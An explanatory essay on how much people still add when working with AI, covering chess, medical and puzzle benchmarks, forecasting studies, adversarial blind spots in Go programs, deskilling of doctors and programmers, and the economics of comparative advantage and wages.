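Chess has the longest record of people and computers working together. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Supporters of human-machine teams have cited this result ever since.

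*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) compared 850 performances by teams of people and chess programs between 2005 and 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. A stronger program, Stockfish 4, was used to judge the moves. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choices, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. People seem to have helped the programs of the time find more of the moves that a much better program would later choose, but without making fewer or smaller errors overall.

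In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use any program they like. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), by the former world correspondence champion Jon Edwards, gives examples of what a person could once add. In a 2017 game, Edwards beat the reigning Russian champion with a new twelfth move he had prepared beforehand. A person came up with the move, which at first glance seemed to lose a piece, and a computer confirmed it.

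Such wins have become rare, and strong correspondence tournaments now sometimes end without a single win. The fifth world champion finished with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd championship with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game, he worked out a long plan to force his opponent's pawns forward that he thought the programs could not foresee. The first stages worked, but the next would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, after which a player can claim a draw. The game ended in a draw anyway.

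So many draws make it hard to measure what people still contribute, because a slightly better player will still draw if both sides have a program that hardly ever loses from a sound position. The draws are good evidence that a person now adds little or nothing to the results, but not that every human idea is worthless. In ordinary play, programs are far stronger than people. TechSpot puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history. By the usual rating formula, Carlsen would score about 1% against it, but this estimate is rough because people and programs mostly earn their ratings against different opponents.

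### From doctors' answers to the Riemann hypothesis

The decline took more than a decade in chess but has been much faster with language models. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) consists of 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 doctors wrote marking criteria. In one part of the study, doctors saw answers by OpenAI's models and tried to write better ones. On average they improved on answers from models of September 2024, but not on answers from models of April 2025, seven months later.

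The marking may favour models, because it rewards long, complete answers that a busy doctor would not normally write. OpenAI's later test, HealthBench Professional (2026), uses requests that clinicians make in their own work, such as questions about a patient's care. Doctors with unlimited time and web access scored lower than OpenAI's best system. The test compares doctors and models working separately, so it doesn't show whether a doctor could still improve the best system's answers.

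ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation designed it to be easy for people and hard for AI. When the foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted for OpenAI's models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Best models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
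| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports the perfect score in November and says users were still finding faults in the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up.

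The two columns differ mostly in how much the model remembers. With the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense it when it grew too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard set-up. Part of people's original lead therefore came from remembering what they had already tried, and developers could give models that ability without training a new one. Small systems are catching up too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of a competition for open-source programs that can run offline scored 72.56%.

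In the most famous recent result in mathematics, the human's role shrank as the work progressed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

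This is one person's account of one proof, and it can't show whether Claude would have chosen a good approach without Alpöge. It suggests that people may remain useful for choosing a direction longer than for carrying out the steps. People aren't needed to check the steps either, because the proof is in a language that lets a computer verify every line.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is a better test of judgement than puzzles or proofs, because nobody can look up the answer and new questions arrive all the time. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

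| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
| --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

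Other comparisons give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several AI systems about as accurate as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually good forecasts. But the superforecasters last made predictions for this test in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each year. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a forecaster who doubted in 2025 that models could compete with the best human forecasters accepts that they are now close. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

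Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for using superforecasters and AI together rather than either alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the sensitivity formula does imply that two equally good judges can gain a lot from each other if their mistakes differ.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when a second forecast improves a first one. Let $g$ be the existing forecast, $f$ the new one, and $y$ the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The combined forecast moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from $g$ to $f$. Write $d = f-g$ for the disagreement and $e = g-y$ for the existing forecast's error. The average squared error of the combination is then

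$$E[(e+\lambda d)^2] = E[e^2] + 2\lambda E[de] + \lambda^2 E[d^2]$$

This is smallest when $\lambda = -E[de]/E[d^2]$, and the improvement over the existing forecast is

$$\frac{(E[de])^2}{E[d^2]}$$

A large disagreement is worth nothing by itself. The new forecast has to disagree in a direction that tends to correct the existing one.

Suppose a model's average squared error is 0.10, and a person's forecasts typically differ from the model's by 20 percentage points, so $E[d^2]$ is 0.04. If $E[de]$ is −0.004, the best combination moves a tenth of the way towards the person. The error falls by 0.0004, which is 0.4% of the model's error. (These figures are invented.)

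Tiwari and colleagues tested the opposite case, whether a weak model can improve a strong forecast. They used 4,974 questions that already had forecasts, mainly from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from crowds of forecasters. The best of four small or old language models had an average squared error 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts. Combining the existing forecasts with the models' forecasts still cut the error by 3.35%. The models contributed less on questions where more people had taken part, presumably because a larger crowd had already used more of the available information.

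By the same reasoning, a person who is less accurate than a model could still improve the model's forecasts. The results of *AIA Forecaster* (2025) suggest that this depends on how good the human forecast is. On questions from actively traded markets, the market price was somewhat more accurate than the paper's AI system. The best combination of the two gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either. On an easier set of market questions, the AI system was more accurate than the market, and adding the market price did not improve its accuracy.

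Correcting a forecast can also improve it more than adding a second one. In Byun and Wilder's analysis of ForecastBench, adjusting people's forecasts for overconfidence and other systematic errors cut their average squared error from 0.514 to 0.154. Adding GPT-5's forecasts left it at 0.154. Byun and Wilder's method is deliberately cautious, so a less cautious way of combining the forecasts might have done better.

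These studies combined forecasts with a formula. Results vary much more when people and models forecast together. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, recruited 78 people to work in teams of three and forecast questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Some teams could use a language model, and Ming then sorted their members by how they had used it. In the table, lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question would score 25.

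| Forecaster | Number of people | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without a model | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who went back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four models alone, average | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The nine people who reasoned back and forth with a model had a lower error than any of the four models alone, the best of which had an error of 4.6. They tended to be curious, humble about what they knew, and good at seeing other points of view. But Ming chose the groups after the fact, and nine people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The average error for all 42 people who had a model was about 13.6, only slightly better than for people without one and far worse than for the models alone. An employer that gives everyone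 a model should expect results closer to that average than to those of the nine, unless it can pick such people in advance or teach others to work as they did.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) found that no combination of people and models predicted better than the best model alone. People and models predicted which of 30 projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money, while the fundraising was still going on. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of pairs of projects correctly, and the best person about 60%. Guessing would get 50%, so the person's lead over chance was only about a third of the model's. When the gap in accuracy is large, the less accurate forecaster can add little.

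### Blind spots in Go programs

The shrinking gains in the first table depend on the assumption that a model's noise follows a bell curve. A model could instead be excellent almost everywhere and terrible in a few situations. The best example is Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones.

Go programs have been far stronger than the best people since about 2017. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. The new program was poor at Go in general, but it won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

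People could learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. An ordinary player watching the games could have noticed the danger before KataGo detected it.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions that contained such rings. In 2024, many of the same researchers tested this defence and two others: training KataGo repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Each defence gave some protection against attacks the researchers already knew, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

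So a large advantage in average performance does not rule out mistakes that a much weaker judge would catch, and a mistake may be hard to fix even after it is found. But people had played against superhuman programs for years without discovering this weakness. A computer search found it, and people then learned to use it. The weakness also rarely matters unless an opponent deliberately steers the game towards it, so it is a better argument for human checks on a bank's fraud detector, which criminals try to fool, than on a model that reads ordinary X-rays. Even at the bank, a program that searches for weaknesses might find more of them than a person who reviews each payment.

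### How people change

People may also become worse partners as they rely on models. A study published in 2025 compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after they began using an AI system that points out growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

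The drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. If the AI system was the cause, the doctors lost skill within months. That loss would matter most when the system fails, or when a doctor is supposed to check it.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised experiment, published in early 2026, in which 52 mostly junior programmers had to use a software library that was new to them. Those who could ask an AI assistant scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who only asked it for code. A profession could therefore lose skill if its new members never acquire it, even if existing members keep theirs.

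People can also adopt a model's mistakes. In experiments published in 2023 by the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, people classified images in a made-up medical task with advice from an AI system that made a consistent error. They kept making the same error after the advice stopped. *Tool and Trainer?* found that AI help made people's errors less alike, but both findings can hold, because people can differ more from one another while each still shares some of the model's mistakes.

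The effects on complementarity add up quickly. In the first row of the first table, the best combination gains about 1.1 points over the model. If the person's sensitivity drops by a fifth, the gain falls to about 0.5 points. If the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.4 instead, the gain falls to about 0.14 points. If both happen, the gain is zero, even though the model has not improved.

Language models' opinions can easily lose their independence too. When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the existing forecast before asking for their own, the value of combining the two forecasts fell by about half. A hospital that wants to keep some independence could have doctors record their own view of a sample of cases before seeing the model's. This would also give the doctors practice and show whether they still had anything to add.

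Experience can also make people better at working with models. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, a reanalysis by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, concluded that the usual assessment of these teams is too pessimistic because it neglects how people learn. Most experiments are short, while a doctor who uses the same system for a year could find out where it tends to fail. But developers now replace their models every few months, and a doctor who has learned the faults of one model may have to start again with the next.

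### Being worth employing

A person can be worth employing even if they don't make any decision more accurate. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, which depends on what other work a person or machine gives up to do a task, not on which of them does it best.

Suppose every patient at a clinic needs one scan read and one letter written. In an hour, a model running on one chip can read 20 scans or write ten letters. A person can read one scan or write four letters in the same time, and the results are no better than the model's. The clinic has 100 hours of chip time and 100 hours of staff time a day, and it divides the chip time between the two tasks so as to serve as many patients as possible.

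| What the staff do | Patients served in a day |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 667 |
| Read scans | 700 |
| Write letters | 933 |

The model is faster at both reading scans and writing letters, but the clinic serves 266 more patients if its staff write the letters. In the time it takes to write one letter, the chip could read two scans, while a person could read only a quarter of one. People are useful here because computing power is scarce, and they would be useful even if their letters were slightly worse.

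Computing power is currently scarce for the hardest tasks. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on GPT-6 Astra's run with the standard set-up. For puzzles that people find easy, paying a person could be cheaper, even if the model scored higher.

### A limit on wages

In the clinic, four letters would take the chip 0.4 hours, so an hour of a person's time is worth 0.4 chip-hours. If the clinic can rent a chip for $100 an hour, it will pay at most $40 an hour for someone to write letters. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo applies this limit to a whole economy. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all valuable work if they have enough computing power, and that the amount of computing power keeps growing. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, as he discloses.)

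Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, advancing science and making decisions. Among his examples of supplementary work are hospitality, the arts and the work of judges. When all work is a bottleneck, total output approaches

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s C_s H_s\right)$$

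where $Q$ is the amount of computing power, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, $C_s$ is the computing power needed to replace one of them, and $A$ is how much output a unit of computing power produces. Each person's wage approaches $A\,C_s$, the value of the computing power that their work saves. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than this, because at a higher wage it would pay to automate their work.

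Comparative advantage doesn't imply that people will always keep some essential tasks to themselves. If people alone wrote the clinic's letters, it could never serve more than 400 patients a day, however many chips it bought. It therefore uses chips for letters too, alongside people. With 10,000 chip-hours a day, the clinic serves about 66,900 patients, of whom its staff account for about 267. Their share of the output has fallen from 29% to 0.4%, although each hour of their work is as useful as before.

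Some patients want a human doctor even if a machine would treat them better. Restrepo replies that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch, for instance with a superb therapist available at any hour. That may be true of the help a patient gets from therapy, but it is less convincing for someone who values having a person listen, because more computing power can't supply that. The limit on wages would not apply to work that people value because a person does it, though its price would still depend on how much people want it and how many others offer it.

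### When computing gets cheaper

However, the limit could fall below what a person needs to live on. If the price of a chip-hour drops from $100 to $5, the most the clinic will pay for an hour of letter-writing drops from $40 to $2. Comparative advantage still gives the clinic a reason to hire people at $2 an hour, but nobody could live on that at today's prices. Matthew Barnett made a similar argument in a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI, stressing that resources such as land would not grow along with the supply of AI workers.

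Restrepo's model partly answers this. If computing power produces everything, cheaper computing makes everything else cheaper too, and a wage of $2 might buy as much as $40 did before. Suppose models become twice as fast at both of the clinic's tasks. An hour of a person's work then saves half as much chip time, but each chip-hour serves twice as many patients, so the person still adds about 2.7 patients an hour.

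Staff fare worse if models improve unevenly. Suppose models become ten times faster at writing letters but no faster at reading scans. An hour of staff time spent on letters is then worth only about 0.7 patients. Switching to scans would raise that to only about 0.8. The value of an hour of staff time has fallen by more than two-thirds because models improved at the one task for which people were comparatively well suited.

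Restrepo proves that workers' total wages can't end up lower than they were before AI. Workers could always set up a separate zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they would work outside it only if that paid at least as well. Individual wages can still fall, and Restrepo expects some workers to suffer sudden losses along the way.

The proof also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AI would have to outbid data centres for land to grow food and energy for heating. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails for wages, but thinks that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But a worker who owns none of those resources could earn less than before and pay more for food and rent.
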